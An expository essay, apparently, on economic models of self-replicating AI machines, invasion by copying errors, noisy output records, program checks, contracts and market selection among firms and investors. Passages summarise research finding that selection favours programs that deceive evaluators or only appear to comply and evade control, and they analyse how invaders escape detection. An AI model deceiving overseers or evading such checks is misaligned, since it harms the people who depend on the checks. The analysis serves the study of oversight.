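| Goods for people | 1 | 0 |

As in the transparent case, each machine must make exactly one copy, either because its target is 1 or because its target is higher but it has run out of electricity.

If the target is 1, the rest of the argument is also the same as before, so the price of electricity and the number of machines are the same as in the benchmark. The machine can have any price, because the firm buys one and sells one.

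If the target is above 1, the machine makes no goods, so its owner can break even only if electricity is free. Machines must be free too, since at any positive price an owner could use more of the free electricity and sell extra copies. With both prices at zero, any goods would be pure profit. The equilibrium therefore holds only if no amount of electricity could make the machine produce goods, so its target must be at the ceiling on output.

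In the transparent case, firms would use the free electricity to run machines with a target of 1. Here they would still like to, but they cannot ask for such a machine.

*An Economy of AI Agents* describes the result as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. The benchmark proof of that theorem relied on no plan being profitable at the equilibrium prices. At the machines-only prices, running a machine with a target of 1 on 1 unit of electricity would earn a profit of 1, but no firm can carry out this plan because very different products share one market and one price. The instability of the efficient equilibrium is a separate problem, because the welfare theorem does not cover what happens after a copying error.

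### How an invader spreads

By Theorem 2, only the machines-only equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. An invader gets the same electricity as every other machine, so it has the same output. If that output is more than 1, a machine with a slightly higher target can make more than one copy and spreads. In the efficient equilibrium, output per machine is 2, so every machine with a target above 1 spreads. In the machines-only equilibrium, output per machine is 1, so no machine can make more than one copy, whatever its target.

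This argument applies well beyond the running example. If machines replace themselves and still leave goods for people, each machine could have made more copies of itself. An invader multiplies by using the surplus that people would otherwise consume.

Ely and Szentes do not calculate how long an invasion takes, but we can for the running example. Suppose copying errors have given one machine in a million a target of 1.1, and every machine runs on an equal share of the electricity. The invaders multiply by 1.1 each generation while the ordinary machines only replace themselves, so the invaders make up half the stock after about 145 generations.

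| Generation | Invaders per ordinary machine | Electricity per machine | Goods for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 130 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 145 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 150 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 155 | 1.98 | 0.34 | 0.004 |

People notice almost nothing for a hundred generations, then lose nearly nine tenths of their goods in the next fifty. The number of machines approaches 3, of which 2 are invaders. If every machine has to run, even a target of 1.1 is enough to use up all the goods.

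A machine with a target of 2 makes 2 copies from 1 unit of electricity and reaches half the stock in about 20 generations. A higher target makes it no faster, because 1 unit of electricity yields only 2 units of output. A machine with a target of 1.01 needs about 1,390 generations. If hardware lasted three years, the machine with a target of 2 would need about sixty years, and one with a target of 1.1 would need more than four centuries. The theorem covers all these cases alike, but a slow invasion would give people much more time to learn to read the programs.

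An owner might identify a 1.1 machine by watching it, since it makes 0.9 units of goods instead of 1. But this would rarely stop the machine from spreading because, as in the transparent case, switching it off is profitable only if its copies sell for less than about 0.09. In the transparent case, the price of 1.1 machines could fall separately from the price of other machines, but here the copies sell at the same price as every other machine because the next buyer cannot tell them apart. If that price is above 1, an owner who knows about the error profits from it.

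### Why electricity is free when none is left over

In the machines-only outcome, electricity costs nothing even though the machines use all of it. More electricity would add output at a rate of 2.25 units per unit of electricity, but all the additional output would be machines. A machine is worth only what its copies will sell for, and the copies are worth only what their own copies will sell for. Nobody along this chain gets anything to consume, so nobody has a reason to pay for the electricity that keeps it going.

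Physical output is 50% higher than in the efficient outcome, but its market value is zero. People still own all the electricity and all the firms but earn nothing from either.

*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) argues that an economy can keep running without paying customers. In its model, people and artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) both use output to maintain themselves and multiply, and production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. At one extreme, machines get only what they need to subsist, and people get the income from the scarce resource, as in the efficient outcome of the running example. At the other extreme, machines produce only for machines.

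In a second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) considers how machines might come to command more resources. They might accumulate property by being more productive or more patient than people, or take resources through superior intelligence or force. Ely and Szentes's machines do neither. People keep their property, but it becomes worthless because the only machines that can use the electricity make nothing people want.

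This also makes the machines-only outcome look strange. At zero prices, a firm breaks even whether it runs its machine or leaves it off. All the electricity goes into machines because the electricity market must clear, but no firm gains by using it. A small change in the assumptions can therefore have a large effect.

### Throwing away surplus machines

One such assumption is that every machine finds a user. Ely and Szentes report in a footnote that letting people throw away surplus machines would make the analysis more cumbersome but "qualitatively the same". They don't show this analysis, but we can work it out for the running example, where throwing away surplus machines greatly changes how quickly people lose their goods.

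Suppose all machines have the same target h, somewhere between 1 and 4, and people can scrap machines at no cost. Each machine makes more copies than the economy needs, so the price of machines falls to 0. A firm takes one for free, gives it enough electricity to get past its target, and sells the goods. New firms enter until the goods only just pay for the electricity, which happens when

f(e) − e f′(e) = h

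This is the benchmark condition with h in place of 1. In the running example, it gives people

(2 − √h)²

units of goods. They get 1 unit when the target is 1, 0.99 when it is 1.01, 0.90 when it is 1.1, 0.34 when it is 2, 0.07 when it is 3 and none when it is 4. With a target of 2, for example, a firm gives its machine about 2.41 units of electricity and gets 2.83 units of output. Two of these are copies, one of which goes on the scrapheap, and the other 0.83 units are goods. There are about 0.41 machines in use, so people get 0.34 units in total.

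If the 1.1 machine takes over, people lose a tenth of their goods instead of all of them. Firms run fewer machines and give each one more electricity, so a large share of the electricity goes to making goods.

This can happen even without a scrapyard. A firm that takes a free machine and leaves it switched off breaks even, just like a firm that runs one. At a target of 2, half the firms could run their machines while the other half left theirs off, and every market would clear. Proposition 3 does not include such equilibria because Ely and Szentes consider only those in which all firms make the same choice. This restriction doesn't affect what people get in the benchmark, but here it excludes every intermediate case between the efficient outcome and the machines-only outcome.

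But none of the intermediate cases is stable. People can't tell the machines apart when they scrap them, so a copy of a 1.2 machine is as likely to survive as a copy of a 1.1 machine. Because the 1.2 machine makes more copies, it gains on the 1.1 machine by about 9 per cent a generation and eventually replaces it. A 1.3 machine can then replace the 1.2 machine in the same way. If every error raised the target by 0.1 and first appeared in one machine in a million, reaching a target of 4 would take thirty takeovers and roughly 10,000 generations.

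A large error causes the damage much sooner. If the first invader has a target of 4, it doubles its numbers relative to the ordinary machines each generation. People have lost half their goods by generation 20 and have about a thousandth left by generation 30. Ely and Szentes are therefore right that scrapping does not change where selection leads, but it does make the loss gradual if the errors are small.

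Firms could not get back from the machines-only outcome by searching for useful machines, because the search would make those machines disappear. Suppose one machine in a million has a target of 1. Since electricity is free, a firm might give its machine a full unit and hope for goods. If all firms did this, the electricity would run only one machine at a time, and the others would stay off. A machine with a target of 4 would make 2 copies, and one with a target of 1 would make a single copy. If half the machines stayed off in each generation, the number with a target of 4 would stay the same, while the number with a target of 1 would halve.

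### Other uses for the electricity

Ely and Szentes also assume that people can only sell their electricity to firms. Suppose instead that people can also heat their homes with it, and that they value a unit used for heating at 0.25 units of goods. The price of electricity then cannot fall below 0.25. A machine that makes only its own replacement earns nothing to cover this price, so the machines-only outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Firms switch the machines off, and people keep the electricity.

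This other use rules out the machines-only outcome however small its value, because any use is worthwhile at a price of zero. But people get only what the other use is worth. If heating is worth 0.25 units per unit of electricity, they get a quarter of what the efficient outcome would give them, and if it is worth 0.01, they get a hundredth.

Heating does not protect the efficient outcome either. In that outcome, electricity costs 1, so people sell all of it to firms, and a machine with a target of 1.1 gets as much electricity as any other. If people can scrap machines, electricity stays worth more to firms than to households until the typical target reaches 2.25. Households then outbid firms, and the machines stop. Hardware lasts only one generation, so the machines cannot be restarted later unless people can build some hardware without them.

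Korinek lists reserving resources for people, through restricted property rights, as one policy for protecting them. People in this economy own all the electricity from the start, so ownership alone does not protect them. Reserving some of the electricity for them would help only to the extent that they could do something useful with it themselves.

People would do better if they could also run production. Suppose a person can bypass a machine's program and operate the hardware by hand, but gets only 30 per cent of what the machine would have produced. At the prices that hold when only machines produce, hardware and electricity are free, so any goods made by hand are profit. People therefore start making goods, which raises the prices of both hardware and electricity until hand production just breaks even.

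In the new equilibrium, a machine and a unit of electricity each cost 0.3 units of goods. Half of the machines run their own programs. Each of these uses 1 unit of electricity to make 2 copies. One copy replaces it, and the other goes to a person who operates it by hand. That person uses 1 unit of electricity to make 0.6 units of goods, which pay for the machine and the electricity. Together, the two machines use 2 units of electricity to make 0.6 units of goods, so the economy's single unit of electricity yields 0.3 units of goods.

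People therefore get 30 per cent of the efficient amount even though no program ever makes goods for them. The same calculation works for any other percentage. If people were as productive as the machines, they would get the full efficient amount, with self-promoting machines supplying all the hardware. This is a much better prospect than heating, but it requires that people can override the programs and still remember how to do the work. After leaving production to machines for a hundred generations, they might have lost that knowledge, and the early stages of an invasion would give them little reason to relearn it.

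### Why rising costs do not protect goods

Tyler Cowen suggested on Marginal Revolution that costs would rise. Rising costs would limit the number of machines, as the fixed supply of electricity already does, but people get nothing when the number of machines reaches the limit.

Stronger crowding lowers the number of machines the economy can sustain, but people still end up with no goods. Suppose crowding destroys another 0.25H² units of output when there are H machines. The economy can then sustain only about 1.77 machines and provide at most about 0.82 units of goods. But in the efficient outcome each machine still produces more than its own replacement, so an invader can still spread. The machines multiply until each can make only one copy, which leaves nothing for people.

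Cowen also suggested considering mutant machines that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. Suppose a machine with a target of 1 makes its copy and its goods as usual, but also overwrites the program on another machine once every ten generations, on average. It spreads by 10 per cent a generation, as the 1.1 machine does, but it adds no hardware, so there is still one machine and people still get 1 unit of goods. Selection for copying can therefore be harmless to people when the copies displace other programs on existing hardware. However, a variant that did the same but had a target of 1.1 would spread by 20 per cent a generation and replace the harmless one.

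## Machines judged by noisy records of their output

Buyers who cannot read a machine's program may still have a record of what it has done. Ely and Szentes consider this the most relevant case in practice, because people often cannot predict what a program will do even when they have its code, but they can observe its results with some error. According to Theorem 3 of their draft, such records do not protect people, even though a market could use them to lower the price of suspicious machines, as it can when every program is readable. The machines-only outcome is the only stable one, however small the errors are.

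### What buyers see

Each machine comes with a record of how many copies its builder made. The record equals the true number plus a random error X between −a and a. If a is 0.1, the record for a builder that made one copy is between 0.9 and 1.1.

A single machine that made two copies instead of one would stand out even in a poor record. A small excess in a large batch is harder to detect, such as when a factory that should use up 1,000 machines to build 1,000 new ones builds 1,010 instead.

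In the efficient outcome every machine makes one copy, so all records lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. Buyers assume any machine with a record in this range is ordinary, so they pay the ordinary price and give it the ordinary amount of electricity. A record outside the range exposes a variant, and Ely and Szentes let buyers treat exposed machines however they like. The possible equilibria are the same two as when buyers see nothing, the efficient one and the machines-only one. In both, all machines in use run the same program, so buyers learn nothing new from the records until an invader appears.

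### Why a small excess pays

An invader with a copying target of h, slightly above 1, makes h copies and leaves a record of h + X. This record can never be too low, but it is too high if the error exceeds 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x (the cumulative distribution of the noise). The copies then pass as ordinary with probability G(1 + a − h). Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the invader, which is that people destroy all its copies whenever the record exposes it. Even then its growth factor is at least

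h · G(1 + a − h)

At h = 1 this equals 1, as it does for every ordinary machine. Raising h adds copies but also adds to the risk of exposure. The net effect of a small increase is

G(1 + a − h) − h · g(1 + a − h)

where g is the density of the noise, which measures how common errors of each size are. At h = 1 the first term is 1 and the second is g(a), the density of the largest possible error. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous. It is zero for errors above a, so it must fall to zero at a itself. The first small increase in h therefore adds copies at the full rate and adds almost no risk, and some invader always spreads.

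Triangular noise makes this concrete. Suppose that small errors are the most common and that the density falls in a straight line to zero at −a and a. An invader with an excess of ε = h − 1 is then exposed with probability ε²/(2a²), as long as ε is at most a. Halving the excess halves the extra copies but cuts the risk to a quarter. With a = 0.1, the figures are:

| Copying target | Chance of exposure | Guaranteed growth factor | Generations from one in a million to half |
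|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.0009 | at most 14,600 |
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.0037 | at most 3,700 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 | at most 2,800 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | no guarantee |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 | no guarantee |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 | no guarantee |

If people destroy every exposed machine, the records stop large departures, and the remaining danger comes from small ones. A machine with a target of 1.1 needs about 145 generations to reach half the stock when buyers see nothing, but it loses nearly half its line in each generation when exposed machines are destroyed.

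The other half of the theorem is that the machines-only outcome is stable. No machine there has enough electricity to make more than one copy, just as when buyers see nothing, so an invader with a high target leaves the same kind of record as the other machines. An invader with a target below 1 may leave an unusual record, and firms would want to find it because it makes goods. But it makes less than one copy however much electricity it gets, so its line dies out.

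### Better records buy time

For triangular noise, the guaranteed growth rate is highest, at about a²/2 per generation, when the excess is about a². At a = 0.1 this rate is 0.5 per cent, which the machine with a target of 1.01 almost exactly achieves. Making the records ten times as accurate (a = 0.01) reduces the best excess to 0.01 per cent and the growth rate to 0.005 per cent. The invasion is then a hundred times slower, taking about 276,000 generations to go from one in a million to half the stock.

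If a generation lasts as long as its hardware, say three years, 2,800 generations take more than 8,000 years and 276,000 take more than 800,000. If a generation lasts a day, the same numbers of generations take about eight years and about 760 years. Ely and Szentes stress that even the slightest departure from perfect transparency leads to catastrophe. They are right about where selection leads, but their definition of stability leaves out how quickly it gets there, and with good records the catastrophe may be too far off to matter.

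These times apply only if people destroy exposed machines, so a more lenient market would have less time. They also cover only the first takeover. If people can scrap surplus machines, they lose about 1 per cent of their goods when machines with a target of 1.01 take over. Buyers would then regard 1.01 as ordinary, and the next small error would start from that target.

### When the largest errors are common

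The theorem depends on large errors being rare. Three calculations not in the draft show how much the result depends on this assumption and on how buyers use the records.

The first replaces triangular noise with uniform noise, for which every error between −a and a is equally likely. The density then drops suddenly from 1/(2a) to zero at the edge, so it is not continuous. The chance of exposure is now ε/(2a), in proportion to the excess, and the invader's growth factor is

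(1 + ε)(1 − ε/(2a))

if people destroy exposed machines. When a is below 1/2, this is less than 1 for every positive excess. With a = 0.1, a machine with a target of 1.01 gains 1 per cent in copies and runs a 5 per cent risk of losing them all, so its line shrinks by about 4 per cent a generation. The market can hold off every invader, although its records are less accurate on average than with triangular noise over the same range.

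The owner of an exposed machine must also have a reason to leave it off. Running it can be profitable, because some of its copies will have records in the normal range and sell at the ordinary price. Running it is never profitable if ordinary machines are free, and the efficient outcome allows any price for them, including zero. As in the transparent case, stability is possible at suitable prices, but nothing ensures that the market will reach them.

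Few real measuring errors behave this way. They usually become gradually rarer as they get larger, which favours Ely and Szentes's assumption. But the result does not require perfectly uniform noise. A small excess brings no net gain whenever the density at the upper edge is above 1, so the result depends on whether the risk rises fast enough with the first small step.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages of AI systems that share software. A common failure sometimes hits every system in a lineage at once. Each system either spends part of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on its own replication. After a failure, people restore systems that helped them with probability s and the others with probability 1 − s. If a lineage helps slightly less often, the share of its systems that people restore falls in proportion, so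 helping can survive even with imperfect judgement if s is high enough.

Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations, helping uses a tenth of a system's resources, and systems can neither restore themselves nor earn other rewards. Lo and Zhao's formula then gives a minimum accuracy of about 86 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, selection favours lineages that help about 8 per cent of the time, and at perfect accuracy it favours those that help 20 per cent of the time. This is more hopeful than Theorem 3 because people need not judge perfectly, but selection preserves only a modest amount of help. Systems that can partly restore themselves help even less.

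Shared failures matter for Theorem 3 too, because its growth bound averages over machines whose recording errors are independent. If each error instead affected an invader's whole line, a line with a target of 1.01 would have a 0.5 per cent chance of being completely destroyed in each generation. It would need about 1,390 generations to grow from one in a million to half the stock, and only about one line in 1,000 would last that long. New copying errors could start further lines, but each would have the same chance of surviving.

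### Checking for exact copies

The second calculation leaves output aside. People compare each new machine's program with the standard one, which they can do without understanding either. Suppose that such a check catches any altered program with probability q, however small the change, and that people destroy what they catch. The invader's growth factor is then at most h(1 − q), so its line shrinks if

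h < 1/(1 − q)

A check that catches 10 per cent of altered programs stops every machine with a target below 1.11. A check that catches half of them stops every invader in the running example, because a machine in the efficient outcome has enough electricity for only 2 copies.

Several weak checks together can catch as much as one strong check. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, combines independent checks on an AI agent's claims by multiplying the chances that each one misses a false claim. By the same rule, two independent checks that each catch 30 per cent of altered programs together catch 51 per cent. The checks must be independent, because two copies of the same scanner would miss the same programs.

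Exact-copy checks work especially well together with output records. The records already stop large excesses, and with triangular noise and a = 0.1, no invader that faces destruction on exposure grows by more than about 0.5 per cent a generation. Comparing a randomly chosen one in 200 new machines with the standard program would remove this advantage. At a = 0.01, one in 20,000 would be enough. Theorem 3 applies only if the chance of detection vanishes faster than the excess, and random program checks keep that chance from vanishing.

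### Machines that design their successors

Checking that a machine is an exact copy of its builder doesn't work when machines design new programs instead of copying their own, because every new machine then differs from its builder whether or not something has gone wrong. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this kind of evolution as a tree of programs. Each program designs its descendants, which may have little in common with it, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get but do not control what the programs design.

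Harris also considers a condition he calls η-locking, under which every program has a probability of at least η of leaving a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. If success at reproducing has an upper limit, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, and average success approaches the highest level that any reachable design can achieve or approach.

A buyer who accepted only exact copies of one approved program would end up with an obsolete machine if newer designs kept replacing older ones. This happens in one of Harris's examples, where each new design is slightly more successful than the last, and the locked copies of any particular design dwindle as copies of later designs replace them. People could approve each new design once and then check for exact copies until the next one. The checks would catch copying errors, but someone would still have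 to understand what each new design does in order to approve it.

Self-designing machines might also learn to influence their records, which machines in Ely and Szentes's economy cannot do. Harris finds that selection favours both deception and real ability if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's success independently of its ability. He suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control. An objective record that nobody can falsify would address both problems, but Theorem 3 already assumes such a record, and its invaders still spread without deceiving anyone.

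### Suspicion and longer records

The third calculation changes what buyers believe. In the model, they treat every record that an ordinary machine could have produced as proof that the machine is ordinary. The effect is strongest with normal (bell-shaped) noise, which has no largest error, so an ordinary machine could produce any record. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a record of 2 is twenty standard deviations above the expected value, yet the model's buyers would ignore it.

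Suppose instead that buyers know that one machine in 1,000 is a mutant with a target of 1.1. With the same noise, a record of 1.15 is about 55 times as likely to come from a mutant as from an ordinary machine. A single reading of 1.15 therefore raises the probability that the machine is a mutant from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent. If its builder's own record also shows 1.15, the probability rises to 75 per cent, and a third such reading raises it to over 99 per cent. Even if only one machine in a million were a mutant, four readings of 1.15 would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

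These are high readings even for a machine with a target of 1.1, and smaller excesses take far longer to detect. Halving the excess quarters the evidence from an average reading but only halves the speed of growth. The table shows how many typical readings buyers need before a machine is as likely as not to be a mutant, if one machine in 1,000 is a mutant with the excess they are looking for.

| Copying target | Readings needed | Growth of the line if buyers follow one line of descent | Size of the family if buyers pool the records of all relatives |
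|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 times | 1.3 machines |
| 1.01 | 345 | 31 times | 4.5 machines |
| 1.001 | 34,500 | unlimited for practical purposes | 35 machines |

Following a single line of descent cannot stop a machine with a target of 1.001, because the machine would take over long before anyone suspected it. Pooling the records of all its relatives works much better, because a growing family supplies more readings in every generation. This requires a family tree of the machines and some idea of where the copying error occurred. Buyers would have to look for errors of many sizes in many places, so they would need more readings than the table shows.

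An owner who recognises a 1.1 machine will still run it unless its copies are nearly worthless, so the next buyer must also have reason to suspect the copies. The copies must therefore come with their family's records.

A simpler remedy is to reject some machines that are probably ordinary. With triangular noise and a = 0.1, people could destroy every machine with a record above 1.09 instead of 1.1. They would lose half a per cent of the ordinary machines, and to make up the loss, the standard program would need a slightly higher target, with the cut-off raised to match. But as a machine's target rose above the standard one, its chance of rejection would increase at least as fast as its number of copies, even for a small excess, so no machine with a higher target could spread. With a = 0.01, the same protection would destroy only 0.005 per cent of ordinary machines, so better records would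 reduce the losses from a lasting defence as well as slow invasions.

No single buyer has a reason to follow this rule, because a machine with a record of 1.095 is almost certainly ordinary, and refusing it leaves a bargain for someone else. Theorem 3 therefore describes what a market does with noisy records. People could protect themselves with the same information if they agreed on a stricter cut-off and enforced it.

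### Contracts with machines

Tyler Cowen suggested on Marginal Revolution that people could offer the machines contracts, and that an optimal contract should be available if the machines are risk-neutral. His argument draws on principal–agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay someone whose effort is hard to observe. A standard result is that an agent that cares only about average income, and can afford occasional losses, will act efficiently if it pays a fixed fee and keeps whatever it produces. Nobody has to monitor the agent, because it bears all the losses from its own mistakes. If such contracts worked on machines, noisy records would matter much less.

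But Ely and Szentes's machines have no preferences, so a reward makes no difference to them. Su states the general point in a proposition he calls trivial. An incentive leaves an agent's best action unchanged if it changes neither what the agent can do nor what it gets from each action. Only a change in the electricity supply can affect these machines.

Su also tested incentives on two language models, in 240 runs on 60 tasks. Wording that promised rewards or was otherwise meant to motivate the models had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that assigned more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. This fits the distinction between pay and electricity, but it is weak evidence that incentives have no effect on language models in general. The experiment was small and did not test whether a model would give up something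 it was otherwise inclined to do.

If machines did respond to pay, people could reward a machine for stopping at one copy. But a copying error might produce a program that responds slightly less to the reward and makes 1.01 copies on average. People would rarely detect this in noisy records, and the program would spread as before. Electricity would be a particularly bad form of payment, because a machine can use it to make more copies.

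Contracts can sometimes help people find out what kind of agent they face. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers an agent that wants payment but understands the world differently from the person hiring it. That person tries out contracts that reveal the agent's understanding, then uses what they learn to offer better ones. This method doesn't work on a fixed program, because the program behaves the same way under every contract.

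Selection can still change a population of machines that ignore pay. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language models became more accurate or used fewer tokens (the units of text they process), depending on which trait the market rewarded. The models had no information about the incentives or the possibility of bankruptcy. People can influence such a population only by changing how many copies each type leaves, as prices do in the transparent case.

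Firms do respond to pay. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends paying AI agents for performance, assuming they maximise their payment minus their costs, and concedes that this partly conflates the agents with the companies that provide them. In the machine economy, a contract with the owner could charge for every copy beyond the first. If machines sell for 1, running a machine with a target of 1.1 earns its owner 1 unit after the electricity bill, so the owner would switch it off only if the charge exceeded 10 units per extra copy. For a target of 1.01, the charge would have to exceed 100 units. The owner would also need to know which machine was at fault before running it. A large enough charge would give firms a reason to find out, for instance by paying for exact-copy checks.

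## Firms and investors that grow by reinvesting

The owners of machines also compete. A firm that earns more than its rivals and reinvests the money grows faster, so firms that operate the way it does should eventually control most of the capital. Economists made this argument about firms long before anyone applied it to AI. In their version, money multiplies instead of machines, and the rule a firm or investor follows when reinvesting corresponds to a machine's program.

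### The market selection hypothesis

Around 1950, critics of standard economics pointed out that few managers could do the calculations that maximising profit requires. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that a theory of markets need not assume any particular motive or any foresight, because firms that make profits survive, whatever the reason for those profits. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms that act as if they maximised profits will expand and the others will shrink, so economists can safely assume that firms maximise profits. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this the market selection hypothesis.

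Alchian's own claim was more modest. As Blume and Easley (2007) recall in *Market Competition and Selection*, he compared the market to a race, which somebody wins even if all the runners are slow. Selection can favour profit maximisers only if some exist. Tjalling Koopmans raised a different objection in 1957. He argued that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should model selection itself and work out its consequences.

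### Firms that grow from their own earnings

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that grow by reinvesting. In the basic model, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or invest in other firms. The firm spends its capital on inputs and sells the output one period later. The owner consumes part of the revenue and reinvests the rest. In the paper's examples, the reinvested fraction always equals the owner's discount factor, β, which is the value today of a unit of satisfaction one period from now. A patient owner has a β close to 1.

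Each period, a firm's capital is therefore multiplied by β times its return. If a firm earns 1.10 for every unit it spends and its owner has a β of 0.95, its capital grows by 4.5 per cent a period. Between equally patient owners, the one whose firm has the consistently higher return ends up with all the capital. But patience can make up for a lower return. With a return of 1.08 and a β of 0.98, capital grows by 5.8 per cent a period. A firm that is the only producer of something people need is safe however badly its owner runs it, because the product's price rises without limit as output shrinks.

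Selection favours profit maximisers, provided their owners are at least as patient as other owners. Friedman's argument also requires the economy to settle into the competitive equilibrium that economists would calculate for such firms, and it may not. A firm's return depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have the capital.

In Blume and Easley's simplest example, one firm makes mostly good X and another makes mostly good Y. People want the two goods in fairly fixed proportions, like tables and chairs. If the X firm has too much capital, it makes too much X and the price of X collapses. The X firm then makes a large loss and the Y firm a large profit, so in the next period there is too much Y. These swings persist if a 1 per cent change in relative prices changes the proportions people buy by less than about 0.4 per cent, and die out if buyers respond more strongly.

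The table shows the result when this figure is a third of a per cent. The table also includes a third firm, not in the original example, that makes 0.3 units of X and 0.7 units of Y from each unit of input. This mixed firm is inefficient, because dividing the input between the other two firms in the ratio 30 to 70 would produce at least as much X and more Y. It is also too small to affect prices.

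| | Competitive equilibrium | Periods with too much Y | Periods with too much X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X firm's share of all capital | 54% | 36% | 79% |
| Output of X | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Output of Y | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Growth factor of the X firm's capital | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.45 |
| Growth factor of the Y firm's capital | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.05 |
| Growth factor of the mixed firm's capital | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.18 |

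Both original firms end each cycle where they began, and consumers are about as badly off as if they had a fifth less of both goods. The mixed firm would slowly die out in the competitive equilibrium, but in the cycle its capital grows by about 92 per cent every two periods. It spreads because its large gains in good periods outweigh its small losses in bad ones.

Blume and Easley find the same effect in an economy with four firms. When buyers are inflexible enough, the two efficient firms disappear and the two inefficient ones remain. An entrepreneur who then rediscovers one of the efficient technologies loses everything, even after starting with a third of all the capital. The efficient firms would win if they merged, since a single owner could move capital between them. In the table, an owner who kept 30 per cent of their capital in the X firm and 70 per cent in the Y firm would double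 their capital every two periods and beat the mixed firm.

A capital market could do the same job. If all investors forecast returns correctly, they never put money into an inefficient firm, so the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the start and selection plays no role. If some investors are wrong, the fate of inefficient firms depends on that of their backers, who need not lose their money. In an example by Blume and Easley, one investor keeps an eighth of his wealth in a plainly inferior firm, while a rival forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone forecast correctly. Unless the rival starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth, he never gets all of it, and his share can keep fluctuating between about 38 and 71 per cent. Blume and Easley chose the rival's investment rule to produce this result, so the example shows only that it is possible.

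### Firms that aim to survive

That economy has no randomness. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) adds random losses and reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. It defines profit as the expected discounted value of all future payouts to the owners. A firm that maximises this keeps a reserve against losses, but only up to the size at which another dollar is worth more to the owners than to the firm. It pays out anything above that. Because the reserve is capped, a run of losses long enough to exhaust it is certain to come eventually.

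A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep building up its reserve. If it starts with a reserve of y, earns m a year on average with variance s, and pays out a steady w, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s]

as long as m exceeds w. Suppose a firm earns 10 million dollars a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. To maximise profit, it should hold a reserve of at most about 84 million and pay out everything above that. Starting from a full reserve, it goes bankrupt after about 120 years on average. A cautious firm that starts with the same reserve and pays out 5 million a year has an 88 per cent chance of never going bankrupt.

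The cautious firm's payouts are worth only about 94 million dollars to investors today, compared with 200 million for the profit maximiser's. The cautious firm can still raise its 84 million if investors have nowhere better to put their money. Dutta and Radner argue that this is the normal case, because the most productive firms are too few to absorb all the capital, and an entrepreneur with an unusually good business can satisfy investors without maximising profit. If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the share of profit maximisers among the survivors eventually falls to zero.

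We can infer little from the result about a market over a few decades, since a profit maximiser may last more than a century. The result also depends on how quickly others can copy the best firm. Dutta and Radner find that Friedman's argument holds only if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then never fund a less productive one. Factories are far from meeting this condition, but software comes much closer.

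### Investors with different beliefs

The results on selection among investors are clearer. They assume complete markets, in which people can buy a claim to a payment in any possible event at any future date. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) shows that among equally patient investors who choose their own savings, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the others. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) allows patience to differ and shows that survival depends only on investors' patience (their discount factors) and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

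For an event that happens with probability p in every period, independently of the past, an investor who believes the probability is b has a survival score of

ln β − [p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets measures the error in the investor's belief. It is zero if b equals p and positive otherwise. The investor with the highest score ends up with all the wealth. For a fair coin, where p is 0.5, four investors compare as follows:

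| Believed chance of heads | Discount factor | ln β | Error of belief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0.020 | −0.072 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.087 | −0.107 |

The patient investor who believes the probability of heads is 0.6 beats the impatient one whose belief is correct. If both have logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their satisfaction. Such an investor saves a fraction β of their wealth and divides it between claims on heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. When the coin lands heads, the patient investor's wealth rises by 24 per cent relative to the other's. When it lands tails, it falls by 17 per cent. After one head and one tail, the patient investor has gained about 2 per cent relative to the other.

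If the two investors start with equal wealth, the patient one typically has 99 per cent of the total after about 430 tosses, although luck still gives the investor with correct beliefs a 13 per cent chance of being ahead at that point. Patience can offset only a limited amount of error. With the same discount factors, the patient investor would lose if they believed the chance of heads was 0.63.

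Market selection can match biological selection exactly. The Oxford economist Thomas Norman shows that when investors have logarithmic utility and each event depends at most on the one before it, their shares of consumption follow the replicator equation. Biologists use this equation to model populations in which each type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average.

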